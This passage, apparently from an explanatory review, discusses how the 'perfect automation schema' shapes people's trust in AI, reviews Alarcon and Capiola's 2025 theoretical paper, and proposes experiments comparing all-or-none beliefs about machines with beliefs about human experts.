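In November 2025, Alarcon and Capiola extended the schema to AI systems in *Explicating the trust process for effective human interaction with artificial intelligence*, a theoretical paper with no new experiment. They treat the schema as a general belief that people form through experience, rather than part of their personality. If so, scores from 2015 or 2019 would be a poor guide to what people expect now, since someone who has seen a chatbot invent a fact may answer differently than before.

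Alarcon and Capiola think that high expectations overlap strongly with a general tendency to trust machines. The 2019 correlation of 0.35 is weaker than that, and would be only about 0.45 after correcting for the inconsistency of the scales. But their model is a sensible way to distinguish the two halves of the schema. They propose that a person's beliefs can serve as information about an unfamiliar system, and can also change how the person processes what they later see. High expectations seem to fit the first role, and all-or-none belief the second.

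### The missing questionnaire about people

Someone who agrees that a machine is broken if it makes an error might judge a doctor or a colleague just as harshly. A high score therefore doesn't show that a person has a special belief about machines. To test for such a belief, researchers would need matching statements about human experts, such as "If an expert makes an error, then they are incompetent."

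*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* shows that it is practical to measure people's general tendencies to trust both humans and machines, although it did not use the schema questionnaire. In its study of systems with different levels of integrity, people who tended to trust machines also trusted every AI application more. In the study that varied performance, the expected correlations appeared consistently only when the systems performed well, so general attitudes may matter less when a system is plainly bad.

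An experimenter could give everyone both questionnaires and then show them the same advice, labelled at random as coming from a machine or a human expert. If the schema is specific to machines, all-or-none belief about machines should predict a loss of trust only under the machine label. If it predicts the loss equally well under both labels, the questionnaire is probably measuring intolerance of mistakes.

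That experiment still would not show that the belief causes the loss of trust. Bad experiences with computers may lead people both to believe that a computer that errs is broken and to give up quickly on a new one. A more direct test would be to persuade a random half of participants that a properly working machine still makes occasional errors, then show everyone the same mistake.
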